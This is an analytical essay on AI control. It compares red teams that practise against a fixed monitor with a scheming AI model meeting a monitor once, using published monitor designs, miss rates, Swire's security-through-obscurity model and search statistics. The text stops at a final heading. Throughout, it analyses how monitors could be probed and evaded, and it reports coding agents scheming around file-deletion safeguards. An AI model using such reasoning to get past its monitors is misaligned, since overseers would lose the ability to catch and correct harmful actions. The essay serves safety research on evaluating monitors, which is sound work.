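# Red-team practice against a fixed monitor, and the feedback a scheming AI model would really get

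## What can a red team do that a deployed model cannot?

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that reviews an AI agent's work and flags what looks harmful. The agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and send requests over a network, often for hours with nobody watching. The monitor is usually a second language model or a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that works on the agent's internal activity. Developers use monitors partly because people do this job badly. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the company's monitor stopped 89% of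 them.

That 89% describes commands that were plainly dangerous. A harder case is an agent that is trying to get something past the monitor. Developers prepare for this case with red teams, which are people or programs that play the attacker in a test. A red team typically works against a fixed monitor, one that stays the same during the test, and can practise on it, making repeated attempts with feedback after each before the attempt that counts. An AI model that secretly meant harm would meet the monitor during real work, perhaps once. How much can be inferred about such a model from a red team's success depends on how the two situations differ.

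### Flags, misses and false alarms

Monitors differ in what they receive. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists an agent's actions, outputs, internal activations and chain of thought, which is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Even so, the monitor described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot use it to persuade the monitor.

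The consequences of a flag also vary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the check comes before the action. If the monitor flags an action, it is blocked, and the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. OpenAI's monitor for customers works after the fact. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it can stop a conversation, but this does not undo any action that has already finished. A flag there means only that someone should review what happened. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* asks users to compare the findings with what they had wanted done. Users can sometimes let the agent continue, but in other cases the chat is over.

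OpenAI checks its own internal traffic more heavily, using the layered system described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, classifiers that need little compute first screen the model's internal activity, and a random 5% of what they let through also gets further review. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs the events behind whatever the reviewer flags. Reviews like these, which happen after the fact and are triggered by a flag or random selection, are audits.

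A monitor can miss harmful actions or raise false alarms on harmless ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In Anthropic's launch figures, a fast first filter, instructed to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged, cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. That reduces interruptions from 85 to 4 per thousand harmless actions, and people would probably switch off a product that interrupted them at the higher rate. The miss rates rest on only 52 cases, all from an agent that was overeager to help, so they are weak evidence about an agent that is trying to hide what it is doing.

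### The scheming model and its stand-in

Researchers call a covertly hostile AI system a scheming model, but their definitions differ. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as covert misalignment, in which the system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers and it conceals its activities, aims or abilities from human oversight. The annotation guide in *SchemeArena* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires both deliberate hiding and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. The broader definition is more useful for monitoring because a monitor has to catch sabotage whatever the motive. In this broader sense, a scheming model pursues goals its developer did not intend and deliberately hides this.

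It is disputed whether any deployed model is a schemer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which examines the claims about scheming, grants that the idea might seem far-fetched to some readers. It says an AI system would need goals that diverge from those of humans, a tendency to pursue them on its own, and enough awareness of the divergence to use subterfuge. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Anthropic lists a misaligned model among the reasons a coding agent might do damage, but says it does not currently see this in practice. *Scheming in the wild* reports that coding agents schemed to get around safeguards against deleting files, and that users lost important files as a result. Even if that account is right, no developer has a set of known schemers on which to measure a monitor's miss rate.

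OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives the general reason for using a red team as a stand-in, which is that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic or too serious to risk in deployment. OpenAI therefore gives AI agents a lot of computing power to draw bad behaviour out of a model by changing the task, observing the response and adapting the next try. It also uses the behaviour they elicit to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain such behaviour.

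Anthropic brought in an outside red team, Apollo Research, for a two-week pilot with synthetic attacks planted in records of real coding work. Apollo shared attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again with a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because Apollo built the attacks to find the places where the monitor fails.

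The loop is clearly good at finding holes, but it is less direct evidence of what a scheming model would achieve. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to update a payment library, and a monitor reviews each step. A red team inserts a harmful action into a copy of the task and reads the monitor's verdict. If the monitor flags the action, the team resets the copy and tries something else, as often as its budget allows, and keeps the attempt that worked. A scheming model with the same assignment has no copy to reset. It acts on the engineer's real code, in a sequence of events it did not choose, and may not get a second attempt if the monitor flags its first.

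In *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its search "iterates against monitor feedback in ways a deployed agent couldn't". Giving the red team this advantage is a conservative assumption. It favours the attacker, so the true risk should be no higher than the measured risk. How much it inflates the measured risk depends on what the feedback consists of.

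### Five quantities inside "feedback"

Feedback is any information about how the monitor judged an attempt, such as a score, a verdict, or a visible consequence. Its value to an attacker depends on five factors that can vary separately: prior knowledge of the monitor, the number of attempts, the information each attempt yields, the consequences of a failed attempt, and whether the lessons carry over to other instances or later models.

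A red team's advantage in prior knowledge over a deployed model may be smaller than one would expect. A developer can brief a red team in full, including on the monitor's instructions, but a good deal of information is already public. Anyone who uses Claude Code can print its monitor's default rules, which include more than twenty grounds for blocking. Anthropic has published an account of how the stages fit together, and OpenAI has described the layers of its own system. Text like this can end up in the training data of later models. A model could not learn the local configuration from it, since each organisation can change which systems the monitor trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows.

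More attempts help even an attacker that learns nothing from them. If a monitor misses a harmful action with probability *m* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 10%, at least one success is 27% likely in three attempts and more than 99% likely in fifty. Real attempts are not independent, because a fixed monitor tends to judge similar actions alike, so the formula overstates the chances of an attacker who repeats similar actions. Still, it shows why a red team's best result and a model's first try are different measurements. Claude Code limits the number of attempts. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and turns to a human, or ends the process if no human is available.

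How much a red team or a model learns from an attempt depends on the kind of feedback it gets. A verdict of "blocked" or "allowed" carries at most one bit of information. A score on a hundred-point scale can carry up to 6.6 bits and, more importantly, distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless try. A red team may be able to get such scores on request. The coding agent in Claude Code gets a verdict with a reason, which is more than one bit and more than the simple picture of an uninformed model allows. When review happens after the action, the model may get no feedback. If an action goes through without comment, it could have escaped notice, passed inspection or still be under investigation, and the model cannot tell which.

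A red team that fails loses some computing time. For a deployed model, the consequences of failure range from trivial to final, and they depend heavily on the monitor's false alarm rate. Anthropic lets the agent continue after a refusal because otherwise every false alarm would end a session. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, finds a refusal in about 10% of its sessions, so a single refusal is weak evidence that an agent is hostile. OpenAI's customers can lose the whole conversation to one flag. In the most serious cases, the developer acts against the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model after unwanted actions, then built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. The new monitoring also made anything the model might have learned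 about the old monitor less useful, which never happens to a red team working against a fixed monitor.

A red team and a deployed model differ most in how much they can carry over from one attempt to the next. A red team keeps notes, so its hundredth attempt draws on the previous ninety-nine. A deployed model runs as many separate instances, and ordinarily what one instance learns stays in its own session and the model's parameters don't change. Lessons could still reach other instances through stored files, published incident reports or further training. Training deserves the most suspicion, because reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. This can turn verdicts from separate attempts into a lasting habit, even if no instance remembers them.

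Ten thousand instances of a model can make many attempts between them, but if none can pass on what it learned, each instance starts with no practice.

### Planning beforehand and help with the scored task

Two red teams with identical feedback can also use it differently. In one kind of test, the attacker can study the monitor, run trials on other tasks and settle on a general approach, but must then apply it to a task it has never seen. In another, the attacker can submit many versions of an attack on the scored task itself and count only the best. Scores from these two tests aren't comparable, just as a mark earned after practising on past papers isn't comparable to one earned by resubmitting the exam until it passes.

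A deployed model could do something like a red team's planning, since it may have seen descriptions of monitors in training and can reason at length before it acts. It would find it much harder to practise on the scored task, because the engineer's request arrives only once, with its own files and history. This difference is smaller when the work is repetitive. An agent that handles near-identical requests all day gets tasks that are only partly new, though it would have to carry something over between sessions to benefit. As a rule, a red-team success that took repeated submissions of the scored task should be discounted more than one that took planning alone.

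A test in Anthropic's announcement comes close to separating the two, though on a related problem. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to measure prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The testers optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, then scored them on other models in 72 scenarios with ten runs each. None succeeded against three newer Claude models with the monitor on, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review in OpenAI's own coding tool. So some of the preparation carried over to a model the testers had not optimised against.

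The published results leave out the model on which the testers practised, so it is impossible to say how much effectiveness the attacks lost when they were transferred to other models. The zero is also weak evidence about the monitor, because the newer Claude models fell for only 0.09% of the attacks on average even with no monitor running. Apollo's separate attack set does not fill the gap, because its material was unfamiliar to the monitor and its developer, while the attacker was free to prepare. To isolate planning, a test would have to make the attacker commit to an approach before revealing the task, and allow only one submission.

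## Why let the attacker practise, and when does secrecy protect a monitor?

Researchers deliberately give red teams favourable conditions. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Buck Shlegeris argues that about half of the research on containing hostile AI systems should assume a skilled, informed and coordinated attacker. He is less enthusiastic about this than he was a year earlier, mainly because he doubts that AI companies will make safety arguments that others can check.

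The case for generous terms begins with a comparison of attackers. Suppose a red team can do everything that a deployed model can do and can also practise. Every strategy open to the model is then open to the red team, so the red team's best result can't be worse. If *A* is the set of the model's strategies, *B* the larger set available to the red team, and *p*(*s*) the chance that strategy *s* succeeds, then

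max *p*(*s*) over *A* ≤ max *p*(*s*) over *B*.

A monitor that holds up against the red team would therefore hold up against the model.

This argument is sound only if *B* contains *A*, and practice alone doesn't ensure that. A red team that can try fifty times but writes worse code than the model is a different attacker, not a stronger one. The red team must also find its best strategy or come close to it, since a failed search shows only that this team found nothing with this budget. And a monitor that fails against a red team that has practised may still catch an attacker that can't practise.

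A developer could measure how well its model plans and give the red team the same ability, but Redwood Research explains that this measurement can err in either direction. A model that hides its ability will score too low. Testers can counter this by training the model on the task until it does its best, but the training may teach it new skills and make the score too high. To tell hidden skills from new ones, testers need many varied tasks, some for training and others for testing. But defeating a safety system may take only a handful of insights, and once a model has learned those, testers have nothing comparable left to test it on. Some of the planning may also happen in the model's internal computation, where it leaves no text to read.

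It is easier to measure whether a model can carry out a plan it has been given than whether it can come up with one. Redwood Research therefore assumes the worst about planning and measures execution. Its tests allow planning beforehand but no practice on the scored tasks, and the model has to produce the harmful action itself.

The remaining argument is that outsiders would struggle to check a developer's claims. If a company may argue that its model doesn't know the monitor, or can't plan well enough to get past it, outsiders have to judge claims that even specialists find hard to test. The company could mislead them deliberately, or fool itself by running several weak experiments and relying on the one that came out well. If each of five independent experiments had a 20% chance of suggesting safety by luck, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. A rule that grants the attacker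 these advantages from the start leaves less room for deception and self-deception, and a regulator could write it down. Someone must still use judgement, such as when deciding which AI models are trustworthy enough to serve as monitors. This argument supports using simple rules when a company has to justify itself to others, but it doesn't show that the resulting number is an accurate estimate of risk.

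Generous rules also undervalue any safety measure that works because the attacker is limited. Suppose monitor X misses 10% of harmful actions from an attacker that has practised and 8% from one that has not, while monitor Y misses 30% and 2%. A developer who looks only at the test with practice will choose X. If the real attacker can't practise, X will let through four times as many harmful actions as Y. Redwood Research accepts that such misjudgements happen and suggests correcting for them case by case. It also concedes that the assumed attacker can become unrealistic. In one study, the researchers needed heavy numerical computation to find the attacker's best rate of attack, and it is hard to believe that a model could find it by reasoning alone.

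Y's advantage depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Whether a defender may count on that is an old dispute in computer security.

### What the enemy knows and what he can try

The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put this as "the enemy knows the system", meaning that designers should expect the enemy to become fully familiar with their system at once. Redwood Research uses the principle as an analogy for testing AI safety measures. It also repeats an anecdote from the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who heard from a former US National Security Agency official that people there assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. Redwood adds that developers may have much more control over what reaches their models than the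 United States had over what reached Moscow.

Both maxims allow secrets but concentrate the secrecy in the key, which is short, random and easy for its owner to replace if it leaks. When the design itself is the secret, a leak exposes everyone who relies on it, and they all need a new design.

Random selection gives some monitors a rough equivalent of a key. A model could know that OpenAI's internal system reviews a random 5% of what its first screen lets through, and still not know which items the system would pick. If the system sampled single actions independently, a sequence of twenty would have a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of escaping selection. Knowing the rule or practising against it would not change that figure. A monitor that relies on an unpublished list of forbidden actions keeps the wrong thing secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because one leak permanently ruins it.

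Kerckhoffs's and Shannon's maxims don't cover how many attempts the enemy gets. In cryptography this hardly matters, because someone who knows how a cipher works can build a copy and experiment on it, and someone who has intercepted a message can attack the same text for years. But an agent may have read a full description of a monitor and still have no copy on which to test a draft. The maxims therefore give a developer good reason to brief the red team on how the monitor works, but they don't by themselves justify unlimited attempts with a score after each one. Justifying that requires either the comparison of attackers above or evidence that a model could get such practice.

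### The first attack and the hundredth

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, asked security specialists on a mailing list how far Kerckhoffs's assumption extends beyond ciphers (Swire (2004), in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*). Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military has a slogan from the Second World War, "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts by observing that these can't both be right everywhere.

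Swire had already worked out most of his answer in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He imagines a pit hidden under leaves on the path to a house. A trespasser may well fall in on his first visit, but if he jumps clear, he will step around the spot on his way out and on every later visit. If he falls in but has companions, they will walk around him, and if he has a radio, he can warn people who have never been near the house. The value of hiding a defence thus depends on whether the attacker has attacked before, how much he learns from each attack, and whether he can pass it on to others. Swire reduces these to one quantity, how closely an attack resembles a first attack. A high wall, by contrast, is visible to everyone and works equally well on the hundredth attempt.

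His example of a software designer shows how much each factor contributes. The designer leaves twelve routes into a program and puts traps on eleven of them, and each trap freezes the program for good. A hacker with one copy gets a single try, with a one in twelve (8%) chance of success. A hacker with many copies can cross off each route that fails, so he has an even chance of success within six tries and is certain to succeed within twelve. If the designer moves the free route at random before every try, crossing off routes no longer helps, but the hacker still has a chance of 1 − (11/12)^12, or about 65%, of succeeding within twelve tries. Moving the traps stops him from learning from his failures, but only a limit on attempts removes the benefit of having many tries.

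The arithmetic is the same for a group. If twelve people each try once, choosing at random without knowing what the others tried, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. If each can see where the earlier ones failed, one of them is certain to get through. A red team that keeps notes is like the second group, while separate instances of a deployed model are like the first as long as they can't learn from each other's attempts.

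Swire thinks that most computer security resembles the second group too, because attacks are easy to repeat. Soldiers die in an assault on a walled city, while a hacker can safely send thousands of probes at a firewall from another continent. By his account, the US military was counting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Popular software runs on millions of machines, so a hacker who learns how to break one copy may be able to break them all. Swire compares this to video games, where players post the secret of a difficult level within days and everyone else looks it up. Hidden traps do little good under these conditions, so designers need defences that work even when attackers know about them.

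He sees exceptions even among computer systems. An attacker who wants to bring down an electricity grid may have to disable several control centres in the right order, and can't rehearse the full attack. Small probes of single parts won't reveal how the whole grid will respond. A scheming model on a long task could be in a similar position if a reviewer later looks at the whole run, because the model can learn little from what happens after one step about how the reviewer would judge all the steps together.

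A defender can also restore the conditions of a first attack by digging several pits, or by filling in old ones and digging new ones at unpredictable intervals, so that even a perfect map from last week is worthless. Cryptographers do this with the one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key for every message, so progress on one message doesn't help an attacker with the next. Swire suggests that software makers could ship many slightly different versions of a program, much as sexual reproduction mixes genes and so prevents one parasite from adapting perfectly to a whole population. The changes have to be properly random. The German operators of the Enigma cipher machine had a rule against certain substitutions that looked too easy, which helped the Allies by leaving fewer combinations to test.

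Swire thinks a defender should change a defence only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The new defence must be at least as good as the old one, and an attacker may intercept a new key on its way to its owner. Changes also burden legitimate users, who may, for example, have to memorise a new password every ninety days.

For monitors, it also matters whether a new version is different enough. In Anthropic's pilot with Apollo Research, an attacker who had saved the attacks that beat the old monitor could have reused about half of them against the strengthened one. The pilot covered one round of changes to one monitor, and changes meant to surprise an attacker, rather than to improve the monitor as these were, might invalidate more attacks. Still, the pilot suggests that replacing a monitor doesn't fully remove the advantage an attacker gained by practising against the old one.

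### The covered pit and the hidden camera

Swire's most useful distinction for monitors is between defences that an attacker can learn about by attacking repeatedly and defences that he can't. People discover a pit when it works, because the leaves collapse and everyone nearby hears the crash. But a burglar can walk past a hidden camera every night for a year and learn nothing, provided that the owner keeps the pictures private. If the owner publishes one, the burglar learns that there is a camera and can work out from the angle roughly where it hangs.

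Swire takes his historical cases from code-breaking, where defenders could expose their secret by using what they had learned. Once the Allies could read Enigma messages, they had to decide how often to act on them. If convoys changed course whenever submarines were waiting, the Germans might conclude that the Allies had broken their cipher, but if convoys never changed course, ships would be sunk. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. It wanted to show the Americans the telegram without revealing how Britain had got it, so it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

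When a monitor blocks an action at once, the agent sees that the action has failed and can connect the failure with what it just did. In Claude Code, the agent also gets a reason for the block and can keep working, at least until it reaches the limit on refusals. A monitor that reviews finished work and alerts only the developer's staff gives the agent no such feedback.

The difference is greatest when nothing visible happens. Let *m* be the miss rate and *q* the chance that a flag leads to something the agent can notice. If the agent takes a harmful action and then sees no reaction, the probability that the monitor missed it is

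*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*)).

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If it blocks everything it flags, *q* is 1 and the result is 100%, so the agent knows that the action got past the check. If review is silent, *q* is 0 and the result is 10%, which is what the agent should have believed before it acted. If half of all flags have visible consequences, the result is 18%. The agent therefore learns the monitor's verdict on every harmful action when blocking is immediate, whether or not the action goes through. Under silent review it learns nothing about the verdicts, even after a thousand attempts.

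Real systems often combine blocking with silent review. If a developer blocks some actions and silently audits others, an agent whose action goes through knows that it passed the first check but not whether it passed the second. Silent review also has the Enigma problem, because it protects nobody until someone acts on a finding, and ending the session or withdrawing the model reveals the review to anyone who can see that response. The developer has an advantage over the Allied commanders, since an instance that has been shut down can't report what happened to it, although a public account of the incident can still reveal it.

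The camera's drawback is that it doesn't stop anyone. If an agent is about to delete a customer's only copy of a database, recording the deletion won't bring the data back. It makes sense to block actions that nobody can undo, even though each block reveals something about the monitor, and to use silent review for actions whose damage a person can repair later.

Swire concludes that firewalls and packaged software should be fairly open, but that computer networks have not weakened the case for keeping surveillance secret. He counts intrusion detection, the software that watches a network for signs of attack, as surveillance. An AI monitor that reviews silently does much the same job, so it is reasonable to keep its exact instructions and thresholds private.

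This conclusion is in tension with the argument for simple rules. If the model can't study a monitor, outsiders can't either, and they have to take the developer's word for how good it is. Swire warns that companies with market power, and government agencies, tend to keep more secret than is good for the public. In his 2004 article, he weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. For a monitor, both effects can be large, since outside testers find holes that the developer overlooked, but a published description may end up in a later model's training data. A developer can get part of the benefit with less of the risk by keeping the details out of public documents and showing them to selected testers.

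### Two objections

When Swire posted his paper to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity called it academic fluff. In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) objected to the whole method of arguing from pits and walls, and said the example of the twelve routes showed that Swire didn't understand the field. When Swire asked what was wrong with the example, Aitel explained that a hacker would never need more than one copy of a program, because anyone can run it as often as they need to.

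Swire replied that this isn't always so, since the program may be running on someone else's system, where the attacker has no continuous access. He admitted that he could have written the example better. But he also claimed that the objection supported his argument, because Aitel had pointed to the number of attempts, which was what Swire said made computers different.

Aitel disagreed. In his reply, *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), he said the two of them were using "attack" for different activities. To a researcher like him, attacking a program means analysing it for weaknesses on a machine he fully controls, where he can return the program to any earlier state. He distinguished this from breaking into somebody's live system. He acknowledged that people sometimes look for weaknesses in software they don't host, as in attacks on web applications, but thought such cases too unusual to support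 a general rule.

Aitel and Swire were both right about the cases they had in mind. A red team works under the conditions that Aitel describes, because it can reset everything after a failure. A deployed model faces a monitor that runs on someone else's system. Swire raised this exception in his defence and Aitel considered it marginal, but it would be the normal case for a scheming model. Aitel's objection therefore seriously weakens Swire's account of packaged software, but it matters much less when that account is applied to monitors.

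Another of Aitel's remarks applies better to monitors. He asked Swire whether he would know if someone had hacked him that day, or had stolen his chair. Copying a file, unlike stealing a chair, may leave no trace. Swire fairly answered that such differences don't change everything about security. But a defender who moves the pits after every attack has to know when an attack has happened. When a monitor misses a harmful action, the developer usually doesn't know either, and so has no particular reason to change anything. Replacing the monitor on a schedule doesn't require the developer to notice attacks, though this means replacing some versions that nobody had beaten.

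Adam Shostack, who writes on computer security, liked the paper but doubted that anyone could apply it reliably. The 2004 version uses a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and rates it only "high" or "low". In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack argues that *L* is harder to estimate than Swire allows, and that a defender who sets it too low will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. In a comment below the post, Swire agreed that *L* is often hard to estimate, but maintained that surveillance is the one clear case, because the defender's whole effort there is to keep sources and methods hidden.

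A developer that overestimates what a model learns from each attempt spends too much on monitoring or holds back a useful system, while one that underestimates it may trust a monitor that a model has learned to get past. A developer that can't measure *L* therefore has reason to set it high, and so to let the red team practise. That reason weakens once someone has measured how much a model learns from a given kind of feedback, which laboratories can do much more easily for a model than for the world's hackers.

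Secrecy can help protect a monitor, but it isn't dependable. In a post for CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, one writer takes some of the blame for spreading the phrase "no security through obscurity" from 1990 onwards. The writer says obscurity does provide some security, because it makes an opponent do more work, but objects to owners who know of a flaw and try to protect themselves by suppressing the news indefinitely. A developer that keeps its monitor's thresholds private while it finds and fixes flaws isn't making that mistake.

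### How fast attackers learn from one another

Swire's argument against secrecy relies on knowledge spreading among attackers. Cheap communication makes it possible for news of a flaw to reach everyone at once, but the security specialists he interviewed thought that it often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script that somebody else wrote and can't continue when one step fails. Swire advised defenders to plan according to the enemy they face. Against a determined and capable one, such as a hostile state in wartime, they should assume that the enemy knows of every flaw that anyone knows of.

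*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on software flaws that their discoverers announced publicly straight away with attacks on flaws that the discoverers first reported privately, so that the makers had time to prepare a fix. The data came from a company that ran intrusion detection systems for its clients. The two researchers write on the LSE's business blog that it covered 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's summary for a Temple University course, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them to the US government's National Vulnerability Database for the characteristics of each flaw. They fitted three statistical models, including a Cox model, which estimates the risk that a firm suffers its first attack on a given day if it has not suffered one yet.

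With immediate disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. But the total number of attacks was about the same under either policy. Attacks on immediately disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. The researchers infer that disclosure also made defenders act faster, and that attackers moved on once an attack stopped working. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), reported a slight fall in total volume, so disclosure probably changed the timing of attacks much more than their number.

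The study is observational, and people who publish a flaw at once may choose different flaws from those who report privately. The models can correct only for differences that the databases record. An alert also shows only that a detection system flagged suspicious activity, not that an attack succeeded. Even so, the result fits Swire's model well, because it shows that knowledge turned what would have been first attacks into repeated ones and that defenders adjusted in response.

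Other data suggest that usable instructions help attackers more than just knowing that a flaw exists. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, an industry report, finds that flaws with public, working attack code are exploited nearly fifteen times as much as flaws without it, across six times as many organisations. It also says that releasing such code before a patch exists brings exploitation forward by 98 days on average. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* instead describes the 98 days as the period in which attackers deploy the code against machines faster than defenders can protect them. Because these are different quantities, the figure is best taken as a sign that the effect is large. Publishing code doesn't cause all of the fifteenfold difference, since people are more likely to write and publish code for flaws that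 are worth attacking.

Attackers can also learn from patches. According to *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, secret flaws and public but unpatched flaws attracted fewer attacks on average than flaws with a patch available. This is probably because a patch shows where the flaw was while many users have yet to install it. A developer that runs its monitor centrally has less of this problem, because it can replace the monitor everywhere at once and leave no old copies to attack.

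All of these figures describe people, who read the news and choose their targets. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams challenge the common assumption that attackers are almost equally likely to exploit any available flaw, and propose instead that attackers avoid unnecessary work. A scheming model might be more persistent than that, but it would also have less access to new information. Unless it could search the web or someone gave it the report, a deployed model would not learn of a newly published weakness until a later round of training included the report. That delay gives the developer time to repair the monitor before a model that has read about the weakness is deployed.

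## How much does practice change the measured risk?

Practice lets an attacker find out which of its options works best, so it is worth most when the options differ widely. Suppose an attacker could carry out a harmful task in twenty ways. The monitor has a 1% miss rate against nineteen of them and a 50% miss rate against the twentieth. A red team that can test freely finds the weak spot and reports 50%. A model that can't test, and can't tell the options apart, has to pick blindly, and its average is

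(19 × 1% + 1 × 50%) / 20 = 3.45%.

The monitor is the same in both cases, but the risk measured with practice is more than fourteen times as high.

This gap appears after little practice. If the red team tries each option once and picks at random among those that got through (or among all twenty if none did), the monitor misses its choice about 24% of the time on average. If it tries each option ten times, the chance that it fails to find the weak spot is less than one in a thousand, and the average miss rate is close to 50%.

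Now suppose the monitor has a 3% miss rate against ten of the options and 3.9% against the other ten. A blind choice still averages 3.45%, but knowing every option's miss rate would raise this only to 3.9%, and the red team would need thousands of trials per option to tell the two groups apart. A red team's best score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of the options it rejected.

Statisticians study this kind of search as a multi-armed bandit problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures how hard it is to identify the best option by summing 1/gap² over all the others, where the gap is an option's distance from the best. With one option at 50% and nineteen at 1%, the sum is about 79. If the best option were at 6% instead, the sum would be 7,600, and the search would need roughly a hundred times as many trials. Small weaknesses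 therefore take much longer to find than large ones, and they gain the attacker little.

The 3.45% miss rate is an average over models that each pick at random, but copies of one model are likely to have the same inclinations. If all of them favour the same option, the developer faces a 95% chance that the miss rate is 1% and a 5% chance that it is 50% everywhere the model runs.

### What noisy trials are worth

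A single trial is rarely conclusive. The monitor may judge the same action differently on a second reading, the agent may carry out the same plan better or worse, and some tasks are easier than others. To see what such trials are worth, suppose that each option has a true quality, meaning how well it works for the attacker, and that the qualities follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, the spread. The attacker estimates the quality of each of *N* options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The expected true quality of its choice is

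*μ* + *r* × *s* × *m*.

Here *r* is the correlation between the attacker's estimates and the true qualities, and *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty options, *m* is 1.87, and an approximation by Chen and Tyler (1999), the inverse normal of 0.5264^(1/*N*), gives 1.86.

Plant breeders use the same formula to predict how much a crop will improve if they keep only the best plants. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* traces it to the statistician Cochran. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies a version to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whatever scores best. A red team works in a similar way.

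If one trial has noise with standard deviation *t*, the average of *n* trials has noise with variance *t*²/*n*. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *t*²/*n*), which is larger than the spread of the true qualities, and the correlation is

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *t*²/*n*).

On average, the highest estimate is *m* of these larger standard deviations above the mean. A share *r*² of that lead is real and the rest is luck, so the real part averages *r* × *s* × *m*.

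The table shows the results for twenty options with *s* = 1 and *t* = 3, so the noise is three times the spread. That ratio is realistic when a verdict can only be "flagged" or "missed". If the options have an average miss rate of 30% and a spread of 15 points, a single verdict has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7), or 46 points. The last column uses these figures.

| Trials per option | Trials in total | *r* | Measured lead of the chosen option | True lead | True miss rate |
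|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.32 | 5.91 | 0.59 | 39% |
| 9 | 180 | 0.71 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 50% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.96 | 1.95 | 1.79 | 57% |

Perfect knowledge would give a lead of 1.87 and a miss rate of 58%. The attacker gains 20 of the possible 28 points in the first 180 trials and only 7 more in the next 1,820. The normal distribution is a rough fit for single verdicts, since a measured lead of 5.91 would put the miss rate above 100%. Even so, the formula's miss rate of 39% is close to the true rate of 37.5%, found by exact calculation for one verdict per option.

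The benefit of adding options grows slowly. The value of *m* is 1.03 for four options, 1.87 for twenty and only about 3.2 for a thousand. Adding options also means that an attacker with a fixed number of trials can test each one fewer times. With 180 trials, testing twenty options nine times each gives a true lead of 1.32, while testing 180 options once each gives about 0.85.

In the formula, *r* need not come from trials. An attacker that has read about the monitor, or can reason about what a reviewer would find suspicious, may be able to predict which options will work. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the truth, it does as well with no trials as an ignorant attacker does with 180. Practice also helps such an attacker less. If it combines its predictions with nine trials per option, *r* rises from 0.71 to 0.82 and the true lead from 1.32 to 1.52, a gain of 0.20, compared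 with 1.32 for an attacker that started with no idea. The effect of practice on the measured risk depends heavily on how well a model can predict a monitor's verdicts without practice, which only experiments can determine.

### Where the formula fails

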